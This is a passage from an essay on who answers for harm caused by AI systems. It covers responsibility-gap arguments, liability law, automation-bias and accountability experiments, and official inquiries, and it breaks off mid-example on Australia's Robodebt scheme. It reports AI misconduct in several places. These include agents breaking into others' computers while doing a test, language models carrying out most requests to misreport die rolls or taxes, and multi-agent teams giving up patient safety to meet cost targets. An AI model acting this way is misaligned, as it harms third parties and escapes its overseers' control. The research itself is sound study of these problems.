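The best-known argument that nobody may be responsible comes from Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He began with ordinary objects. If someone uses a candle properly and burns the house down, people hold the user responsible. If the candle explodes, they hold the manufacturer responsible, because exploding is not among the things a candle's user expects to have to control. Learning machines upset this division, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

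1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. Some machines go on learning while in use, so their behaviour depends on experience that neither the maker nor the operator chose.
3. The maker and the operator therefore cannot adequately predict or control what such a machine does.
4. When it causes harm as a result, it is unfair to hold either of them responsible, and nobody else is a better candidate.

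Some harms are therefore no one's responsibility. Matthias thought society could avoid this only by giving up machines that learn, and he considered that unrealistic. In one of his examples, a robot pet learns to gallop because galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a child. The manufacturer never programmed it to gallop, and the parents only switched it on.

Accidents without a culprit are not new. If a technician steering a Mars vehicle by radio loses it in a sandstorm, nobody is to blame, and society spreads the cost through taxes or insurance. Matthias worried that such cases would multiply as people came to depend on machines they could not control.

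The second premise is a poor fit for many current products, because a language model often stays fixed between updates and its developer can test the same model it sells. But the third premise does not depend on the second, because even a fixed model can fail in conditions that nobody tested.

The step from the third premise to the fourth is weaker. People often answer for a risk without having predicted the particular harm. Nobody would excuse a haulier who sends out a lorry with worn brakes because he could not say at which junction it would fail to stop. A developer who knows that an agent takes harmful shortcuts in 4% of test runs is in a similar position. Matthias dismissed such statistical knowledge in a footnote, because a good average does not guarantee how a particular lift or robot will behave. Yet in another footnote he allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling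 a learning lift without properly advertising its dangers. That concession limits the responsibility gap to harms of a kind nobody could have foreseen and harms from known risks that were worth taking.

Much also depends on what "responsible" means. Matthias mentions two senses. In the first, a responsible person should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs; in the second, she is a fitting target for reactions such as resentment and praise. Control matters far more to the second sense, since people can owe an explanation of an accident they could not have prevented. Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that the dispute repeats an older one in philosophy about how much weight such reactions should carry.

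### Many hands and other barriers

In practice there are often too many people to blame. Helen Nissenbaum, in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), described four barriers to accountability in computing:

- **Many hands.** So many people contribute to a system that it is hard to find whose act caused the harm.
- **Bugs.** Developers treat errors as a natural hazard of software, for which nobody is at fault.
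- **The computer as scapegoat.** People blame the machine and stop looking for the humans behind it.
- **Ownership without liability.** Companies keep the rights of owners while disclaiming the damage, usually in the terms of use.

Nissenbaum co-wrote *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which applies these barriers to machine learning. More hands are now involved. One team defines the task and collects the data, another trains many versions of a model and picks the one with the best average score, and a third monitors it in use. They often start from another company's model, itself the work of many people. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing a harm to its source as a solvable technical problem.

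Bugs have become a more plausible excuse because statistical systems always make some errors. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with a promised accuracy of 94%. Its developers can describe any single mistake as part of the expected 6%. If accuracy then falls, they can call that a bug too, when the cause may be negligence or a change in the patients. But the standard for which errors are unavoidable changes over time. Once good tools exist for catching a type of error, failing to use them starts to look careless.

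Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that several different things can be missing when people speak of a responsibility gap:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person whom it is fair to blame | An automated car crashes in a way no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | A person able to explain her own decision to others | A doctor cannot tell a patient why the software suggested a diagnosis |
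| Public accountability | A public body able to explain its decisions to a forum | A welfare agency's contractor cannot or will not say why its software made mistakes |
| Active responsibility | People who know they should prevent harm and are able and willing to do so | A manager sincerely believes that users' privacy is not her concern |

Matthias's argument concerns the culpability gap. Closing it need not close the other three, and paying compensation may not close any of the four. An organisation can sometimes deal with the other three in advance. For instance, a welfare agency can refuse to buy software if the supplier will not explain the software's errors.

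### Answering for the decision to deploy

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply to Matthias that using an unpredictable system is itself a choice. A commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable weapon on a mission can be culpable for the civilians it kills. A car company manager can also be culpable for putting a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can adequately predict what it will do. They are less sure about the engineers, who usually have less say over whether a product ships.

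This covers many cases, but sometimes the decision to deploy a system is reasonable. Matthias describes one that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it err towards false alarms because missing a cancer is worse. A healthy patient frightened by a false diagnosis has been harmed, but it is hard to say that anyone acted wrongly.

Simpson and Müller (2016) accept that sometimes nobody is to blame for harm. Bridges occasionally collapse without anyone being culpable, and society tolerates this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would require the risk of failure to be as low as technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers would then in effect decide what is feasible, and so whether they themselves are to blame. For much the same reason, courts hearing medical negligence cases have been moving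 away from relying entirely on doctors' opinions. The objection is sound, but it concerns who sets the standard of care and does not show that someone is to blame for every accident.

An organisation can also assign duties before anything goes wrong. Someone who agrees to read an agent's logs every week and does not is at fault for that omission, even if nobody could have predicted what the logs would contain. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the part of the EU's code for general-purpose AI that covers such duties. The code requires providers to allocate four responsibilities for the most serious risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Providers must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power to carry them out.

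Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some choices leave a moral stain whatever a person does, as when a physician can save only one of two patients. People cope by pretending the choice was easy, by handing it to someone else, or by making it and living with the guilt. Handing the choice to another person moves the guilt to them, but a machine feels none. Danaher claims only that this is sometimes an advantage, and he accepts that some automated systems make the burden worse.

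His argument has little bearing on unexpected outcomes, because in his central cases people know that someone will lose and cannot bear to choose who. If the machine picks the wrong patient because it misread a blood test, it is faulty and has not relieved the hospital of a tragic choice. Even when the machine works, somebody chose the rule it follows, and the losing patient's family can reasonably ask that person to defend it.

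### The moral crumple zone

Assigning responsibility to the wrong person can itself cause harm. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, borrows a term from car design, where a crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator who had little control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Her main example from aviation is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. It hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. The official French report described several causes, including training and the feedback the crew received from the aircraft, but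 American news coverage concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but it had not yet replaced the ones on this plane.

The rules encouraged this reading of the crash. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating an aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does. Regulators also certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. So when a handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed. Yet pilots who mostly watch a computer fly get little practice at flying, and people are generally bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency.

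Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the operators could not see the fault, and that months of investigation had already identified the manufacturer as responsible by the time the story broke. She expects crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents, and she applies the idea to the test driver in Uber's fatal crash of 2018. Her evidence, a handful of famous cases and their press coverage, shows that misplaced blame happens and suggests why, but cannot show how often it happens. She was also writing about public perceptions, which may influence legal liability without determining it.

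Oversight of an AI system deserves suspicion when it relies mainly on a person signing off on the output. After an accident, a hospital, for example, can point to that signature even if the person lacked the time and information to disagree.

### A rule for assigning duties

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci suggest that, at a minimum, for each important action of a system, at least one person should understand what the system can and cannot do, recognise their own responsibility for it, and be able to carry that responsibility out. When several organisations are involved, it is useful to have a more detailed rule that assigns duty according to control, knowledge, the ability to prevent harm, and formal role.

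These four often belong to different parties. Someone who knows of a danger but cannot remove it should at least have to warn those who can. Someone who controls a system but does not know its weaknesses should have to test it or ask. A formal role is useful because it stops everyone from assuming somebody else is checking. But a person who has the role without the other three becomes a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures they had little control over.

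In an invented case, a developer sells access to a language model, and an integrator uses it to build a tool that summarises patients' records. The developer releases a cheaper version and warns customers that it sometimes drops details from very long documents. The integrator adopts this version after testing it only on short records, and does not pass on the warning. A hospital using the tool had agreed to compare a sample of summaries with the full records every month, but has stopped for lack of staff. A clinician with six minutes per patient reads a summary that omits a penicillin allergy. The patient is too confused to answer questions. The clinician prescribes penicillin, and the patient has a severe reaction.

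| Party | Control and knowledge | What it could have done | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Controlled the model and knew the weakness | Warn customers, which it did | Warn clearly and act on reports of failures |
| Integrator | Chose the version and had read the warning | Test long records or keep the old version | Test the tool for its actual use and pass on warnings |
| Hospital | Controlled staffing and had agreed to the checks | Resume the checks or suspend the tool | Monitor the tool and explain the accident to the patient |
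| Clinician | Could not change the tool and had no warning | Read the full record, though seldom in six minutes | Use ordinary care and report errors she notices |

The integrator carries most of the fault and the hospital a good deal. The clinician probably carries the least, although she made the last mistake before the harm. She would carry more if the patient had been alert, because asking about allergies takes seconds, or if she had noticed two missing allergies the month before and told nobody. If the developer had concealed the weakness, much of the integrator's fault would move to the developer.

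The rule shows what the integrator and the hospital should each have been doing before the accident. This is more useful to the next hospital than exact percentages of blame, which the rule does not produce. Reasonable people could disagree about how to divide the blame between the two.

The facts are harder to establish when several AI agents or robots act together. The machine's vendor, the algorithm's provider and the factory operator each have reason to blame the others. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) propose a tamper-evident record of every command one agent sends another, and a way to work out which commands mattered. Suppose two robots each send a command that would have been enough on its own to cause an injury. Removing only one command would not have prevented the injury, so a simple test of whether it would have happened anyway clears both robots. Du and Chen use a measure that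 in simple cases equals 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other things that would have to change before a given command made the difference. Here k is 1, so each robot scores one half. The scores measure degrees of involvement and need not add up to one.

Du and Chen's method reports separately whether a party had a duty, whether it breached that duty, whether the breach made a difference, and what harm resulted. They offer it as an input to human and legal judgement. It can find a party culpable only for breaching a duty registered beforehand, so it depends on the kind of assignment described above. It also misses any influence outside the recorded channel, such as a manager's remark in a corridor.

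### Fault and strict liability

The law can also make people pay for harm. Under fault-based liability, usually called negligence, an injured person must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. Under strict liability, a defendant can be liable even after taking reasonable care. American product law has long used both. Turner and Richardson (1999) explain that the standard for design defects is based on negligence, while manufacturing defects bring strict liability. Copies of a program are normally identical, so most faults in an AI model look more like design defects.

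To see the incentives, suppose a medical tool injures ten patients a year, at a cost of €50,000 each. One test costs €200,000 a year and would reduce the injuries to four. A further test costs €150,000 and would reduce them to two. The first test is worth buying because it saves €300,000 in injury costs, but the second would save only €100,000, which is less than its price.

Under strict liability, the firm pays for its tests and for every injury. It buys the first test because spending €400,000 on the test and the remaining injuries is cheaper than paying €500,000 for ten injuries. Under negligence, it also buys the first test if courts judge reasonable care correctly, but it spends only €200,000 because it owes nothing to the four patients who are still injured. The level of care is the same under both rules, but under negligence the patients bear the remaining €200,000.

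That difference affects whether the firm should sell the tool. If the tool earns €300,000 a year, the firm makes €100,000 under negligence and loses €100,000 under strict liability. If those earnings roughly measure the tool's value to users, selling it costs society more than it is worth, and only strict liability gives the firm a reason to stop. The legal economist Steven Shavell made this point more generally in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). But when strict liability makes the supplier pay for everything, a hospital has less financial reason to monitor the tool, unless courts reduce the award when the hospital was careless.

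AI makes both negligence and strict liability harder to apply. A court can apply a negligence standard only if it can work out what reasonable testing would have been, and there may be no settled practice for testing a new kind of agent. Strict liability avoids that question, but the injured person still has to show that the product caused the harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that a rich company may simply pay the damages, and that no liability rule punishes a dangerous practice until it causes harm that someone can prove.

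The arithmetic also assumes that firms know the odds, that injured people sue and win, and that courts value injuries correctly. We can establish by argument that the integrator in the invented case ought to answer for the harm, but not whether making it pay would lead other integrators to test more long records.

### From an airline's chatbot to European product law

A small Canadian case, Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), shows how ordinary negligence law can deal with a machine's mistake. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But the airline did not allow applications after travel, a rule stated on another page of its website, and refused to refund him.

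Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The argument is a very clear example of Nissenbaum's scapegoat. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, for a total of C$812.02 with interest and fees.

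The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia, and its decisions do not bind other courts, but its reasoning avoids the responsibility gap. The airline could be held responsible without anyone having predicted that particular answer, because it had put the chatbot in front of customers and could have taken more care over its answers.

The European Union has chosen strict liability for some of the same problems. The European Commission's *Liability for defective products* dates the rules to 1985 and their update to 2024. The revised directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date, so evidence of its effects will take years to appear.

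Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a court may consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale. Judges can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. In the invented hospital case, the patient could claim against the integrator, and against the developer if the model was a defective component, without proving that either was careless. A claim against the hospital for neglecting its checks would normally still depend on national negligence law.

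The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the liability of a company that sells an agent under its own brand with the position of JPMorgan's customers, who bear the losses the bank's AI agent causes. Moffatt's claim, which was only about money, would also fail under the directive, and he would have to rely on contract or consumer law. The directive also gives manufacturers a defence if they show that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though countries may restrict this defence. Where it applies, an injured person can go uncompensated for an outcome that nobody could have foreseen.

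A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped people bring fault-based claims by letting courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The incidents of 2026 revived the argument. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps the withdrawal left. Jahangir notes that the debate now extends to harm during testing, before commercial release. Product law is poorly suited to such cases because the product may not yet be on the market.

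Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers remain divided. One Green member remarked that nobody calls a phone charger innovative when it explodes in a house. The comparison works for injuries and fires, which the revised product rules already cover, but it is less helpful for deciding what new rules should do about financial loss or a careless deployer.

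### Computer crime without an intruder

Criminal law raises a different problem, because many offences require a guilty state of mind. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or exceeded the access they had. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, argue that when an AI system breaks into a computer by itself, no party is clearly responsible.

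A prosecutor would need to show that a person intended the break-in. Intent is easy to show if an engineer told the agent to break in, but very hard to show if he told it to complete a test and it broke in along the way. A company that has watched its agents do this several times and runs them again with the same access falls somewhere in between. Most people would call that reckless, but being reckless about what an agent might do is not obviously the same as intending the break-in.

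Fischer and Presta conclude that companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents break out and hack others. That is too broad if it includes civil claims, since negligence does not require intent. The owner of a hacked computer would have to prove carelessness and a loss that the law recognises. Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported attacks exposed no personal data, so the loss may be small or hard to show. A developer could then escape a criminal charge for lack of intent and a civil claim for lack of damage. The owner would have to rely on reporting duties or the developer's goodwill for an explanation.

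## Behavioural experiments: does making someone responsible change what they do

Liability rules and named duties prevent harm only if people act differently when they know they will have to answer for the result, and experiments can test whether they do.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

Automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's advice without checking it, leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a commission error, she follows the machine's wrong advice even though better evidence in front of her contradicts it.

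*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates did a simplified flying task on a computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid missed six of the 100 events and gave six wrong instructions. Skitka told the students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

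Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so they were not especially trusting. The aid also raised their total score from about 84% correct to 89%. An employer who looked only at total scores would rightly conclude that the aid helped, but could easily overlook the new mistakes that came with it.

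In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick used a similar task to test whether making students justify their performance would reduce these errors. Students who expected to justify their accuracy or their overall performance made fewer errors of both kinds. Having to justify their speed, or how well they tracked the target, had no comparable effect. If the same is true at work, a hospital that questions its staff mainly about waiting times should not expect them to catch more of a machine's mistakes.

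*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar benefit among 52 students who did a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students the researchers had made accountable.

Professionals may be harder to influence. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on pilots flying simulated trips in computerised cockpits, it made no significant difference, possibly because most of the pilots already felt answerable for their flying. Pilots who felt accountable regardless of the experimenters' instructions checked the automation more and made fewer errors. This is only a correlation, and careful pilots may both feel more responsible and check more.

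### What people answer for, and to whom

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on many kinds of judgement and concluded that only some forms of accountability make people think harder. People are more self-critical if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves. It also helps if they don't know the audience's views, and if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares about accuracy and about how people reached their decision. People who know what the audience thinks tend to move towards that view, and people who have already committed themselves tend to look for ways to defend what they did.

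These conditions are hard to meet. A safety reviewer usually knows that her manager wants to launch the product, and she may not learn that she has to justify her approval until something has gone wrong.

Lerner and Tetlock distinguish process accountability, where a person answers for how she reached a decision, from outcome accountability, where she answers for how it turned out. The distinction matters when designing an oversight job, because a reviewer who tested a system thoroughly but missed a very rare fault would be judged well on process and badly on outcome. Laboratory research has mostly favoured process accountability. Someone who will be judged on results has a reason to stick with a failing choice in the hope that it eventually succeeds, while someone who must defend her method has more reason to weigh the evidence evenly.

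In three experiments in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011), process accountability led to better judgements in simple tasks, where participants could weigh each clue separately, but not in complex tasks, where the meaning of one clue depended on the others. Having to defend a method seems to encourage step-by-step analysis, which is good for adding up clues but less useful for recognising a pattern. Checking that a loan program used the right income is a simple task in this sense, while noticing that a fluent summary of a patient's record leaves out something important is probably closer to a complex one.

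In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock add that the research favouring process accountability overlooks, among other things, the relationships between people at work and those they answer to. If a manager asks only whether the reviewer followed the procedure, the reviewer may follow it without much thought.

### Human overseers and faulty advice

Many oversight rules do little more than tell a person that the final decision is hers. Kupfer et al. (2023) tested such a reminder on participants who chose among job applicants with the help of an AI system's recommendations. Some first read that the system could make errors, some read that they were responsible for the decision, and others read only general information. The warning about errors made participants check the recommendations more thoroughly, but the reminder of responsibility did not.

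In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and compared the tasks they assign to overseers with research on what people can do. He concluded that human overseers generally cannot perform these tasks. He also argued that having overseers makes faulty algorithms look acceptable and can turn the overseers into what Elish calls moral crumple zones. Green proposes requiring agencies to produce evidence that a form of oversight works before they rely on it.

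The problem persists with language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases along with a chatbot's advice. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for the others, although all 44 had taken a course on using AI.

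The evidence is mixed. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. They presented advice as coming from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the human expert, though they may still have deferred too much to both. In the second experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a group stereotype, whatever its source. The third experiment, which used civil servants, found no such pattern. It took place soon after a scandal over a discriminatory government algorithm, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think had made the officials more alert.

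*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examines staff deciding, in their real jobs, which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. A technical fault had caused their risk-scoring tool to show some wrong scores. The staff were less likely to follow a recommendation based on a wrong score, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had the details of each report, so they did not depend on the score alone. Skitka's students had reliable gauges too, but the joystick took up most of their attention. Time pressure and complex tasks tend to increase over-reliance, so reading speed and staffing may matter as much as a sense of duty.

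Overseers can also override a system too often. People show algorithm aversion, which means they prefer their own judgement to that of a machine they know is more accurate. An overseer who rejects half of a good system's advice looks independent but may be doing harm.

### Letting a machine do the cheating

Participants in the oversight studies had no particular reason to want a wrong answer. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied people who did have a reason in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants watched ten die rolls in private and reported the results, earning one US cent per point reported. An honest report earned 35 cents on average, and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

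The first study assigned 597 people at random either to report the rolls themselves or to delegate the reporting to a machine in one of three ways. Some delegators wrote rules for which number the machine should report for each roll. Others chose a set of training examples, which were honest, sometimes inflated or always six. The remaining delegators set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

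| Who reported the rolls, and on what instructions | Share of participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A machine, following explicit rules | About 75% |
| A machine, trained on chosen examples | About 50% |
| A machine, given a goal on a dial | About 15% |

A second study let 801 people decide whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty varied with the form of instruction in almost the same way as in the first. Köbis and colleagues had to define honesty differently for each kind of instruction, but the main results held when they compared the reported rolls directly. Their explanation is that setting a dial spares people the discomfort of ordering a lie. Using a dial probably also makes a later investigation harder, because it leaves no written order to cheat.

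When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they asked human and machine agents about equally often. In this die task and in another about declaring income for tax, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat fully, although they lost money by refusing. Language models carried out about 95% of such requests in the die task and 60% in the tax task. A company that replaces clerks with software may therefore lose a check it didn't know it had, because clerks sometimes refuse to cheat.

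Köbis and colleagues then added warnings to the models' instructions. A general reminder about fairness and integrity was less effective than a flat ban on misreporting die rolls, placed directly after the user's own request. But writing such a specific ban requires foreseeing the misconduct. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are well behind those of late 2026, so the compliance rates are probably out of date. The finding about dials depends on human psychology, so it is likely to hold for longer.

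### Showing developers a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, intends its code of ethics to guide decisions of this kind. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether it does, with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. The participants imagined joining a company as its lead developer. Roughly half read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. All of them then considered 11 dilemmas, and for each one chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

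The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions for either students or professionals. The result was the same when the researchers counted only students in the code group who had opened the full text or spent at least 30 seconds on the company's page.

One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen "Dieselgate" scandal, in which software reduced a car's emissions only when it detected an official test. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code of ethics, 21 (43%) chose to write the cheating software, compared with 21 of the 56 (38%) who had not seen it. With so few people, the figures are compatible with anything from a 13-point reduction in cheating to a 24-point increase. The comparison group had also read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested a detailed code against a vague one. The results don't rule out a modest benefit, and experiments on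 codes in other fields have had mixed results. Still, about two in five of the experienced developers who saw the code chose to rig the test, so it is not much of a safeguard by itself.

Recent news may have more influence. None of the 19 students who afterwards mentioned Dieselgate had chosen to write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 had. This could be because students who follow the news differ in other ways. But the Dutch civil servants had also just lived through a scandal. McNamara and colleagues suggest helping developers see the parallels between their own decisions and notorious cases.

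### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Responsibility can also weaken when several people share it. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), John Darley and Bibb Latané let students overhear what sounded like another student having a seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85% of those who believed they were the only listener went for help, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and it seems to affect people who supervise machines as well. In *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues repeated the flying task with pairs, who missed problems and followed bad instructions as often as people working alone.

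Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the same effect among AI agents. They gave a programming job either to a single agent or to a team in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders. Every agent in a team ran on the same model. The researchers tested five Anthropic models, usually running each arrangement about 30 times.

The agents' first job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers tested each program on 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were meant to catch at least 95% of the sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but they could not do both. Discharging everyone would cost $50,000 and each treatment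 adds $3,500, so a budget of $100,000 for the 100 patients pays for at most 14 treatments. A program that met the cost goal would therefore miss at least half of the patients with sepsis.

Teams gave up far more safety than single agents did with three of the five models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, teams caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than single agents did, missing roughly 16 more patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

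The second job was to write a program that recommends 50 news articles from a pool of 90, half of which were misinformation. The goals were 5 million views and no more than 5% misinformation. Even the 50 most popular articles would reach only about 4.3 million views, and 72% of those articles were misinformation. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. So a developer cannot assume that a model whose teams behave well on one task will also behave well on another.

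Srinivasan and colleagues then tried four ways to improve the teams. In three of them, they added a group chat, had agents review one another's work, or had the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system. In the fourth, the manager appointed one coder as safety lead, with the power to change any file. The table gives the average improvement over an ordinary team for each change, across all five models.

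| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News program |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 points | +12.4 points |
| Team with group chat | +12.5 (not significant) | +4.3 |
| Team with safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 (not significant) |
| Team with safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |

Only the combination worked reliably. A safety lead alone more than closed the gap on the sepsis task but had almost no effect on the news task. Peer review did not reliably help on either task, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not close the gap.

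To find out why, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, noticed that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. When the researchers adjusted for these behaviours, the single agent's advantage fell from 24 points to 4 on the sepsis task, but only from 12.4 to 10.4 on the news task. Diffusion of responsibility therefore explains most of the gap on the sepsis task and little of the gap on the news task. Even the sepsis result is an association, because the researchers randomly assigned the arrangements but not the checking. The safety document seems instead to have made agents more cautious without making them check more.

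In a third task, agents wrote consulting proposals for ten clients, some of whom wanted help with things like evading sanctions. With Opus 4.1, teams wrote proposals that were less ethical than a single agent's, but adding an independent ethics lead made the teams' proposals more ethical than the single agent's. A Claude model graded the proposals, and a second Claude model largely agreed with its scores. All the agents were Claude models too, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently.

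Developers train agents to stay within their assigned task, which helps explain why an agent might ignore a problem in somebody else's file. In the visa case, the trouble began when a model went beyond its task. Telling every agent to fix whatever looks wrong could lead more of them to do the same. Appointing a safety lead is a neater solution because only one agent has permission to go beyond its own part.

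### From an hour in a laboratory to years in a job

General appeals to responsibility did little for Kupfer's recruiters or for the teams of coding agents. Both did better when someone knew what could go wrong or had the specific job of checking the work as a whole. But a software safety lead is not accountable in Bovens's sense, since it does not expect to be questioned afterwards and has nothing to lose. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore provide evidence for giving one party a clear duty and the power to carry it out. The case for making people explain themselves to a forum rests on the human experiments, which are older and mostly used students.

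Those experiments were also short. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, told half of 40 people to expect an interview, then had all 40 play a computer game with an automated partner. The two groups differed significantly on three of 11 measures. Wilkins points out that nobody knows how long such effects last or how often an organisation would have to renew them. A student who expects questions within the hour has good reason to stay alert, but a clerk may approve thousands of correct outputs over several years before anyone asks about one.

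In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise what the people they answered to would find acceptable rather than the most accurate information. Lerner and Tetlock's review would predict this for people who know their audience's views. The finding is a reason for safety reviewers to answer to someone who does not profit from the launch.

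The experiments' low stakes could bias the results in either direction. Participants who cheat on die rolls gain about 25 cents, and developers who refuse to write hypothetical software don't risk their jobs. With a career at risk, people might check more carefully, or they might keep quiet. Engineers at Volkswagen objected to the emissions software, but they told only their managers, who went ahead, and not the authorities.

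## Official inquiries: government algorithms and a fatal self-driving test

Warnings like those of the Volkswagen engineers usually stay in internal emails and memos unless an official inquiry demands them. Such inquiries have examined an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments, a Dutch system for finding benefit fraud, and a self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

### Robodebt and the averaging error

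Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and each payment depends on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office records their income for the whole year. From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared the two, looking for people it had overpaid as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. When the figures disagreed, it often divided the annual income evenly between the fortnights, a method called income averaging, and demanded repayment on that basis. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, used a simple fixed rule and did not learn from data.

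Suppose, to simplify the real rules, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits with no earnings. She correctly receives 13 × A$500 = A$6,500.

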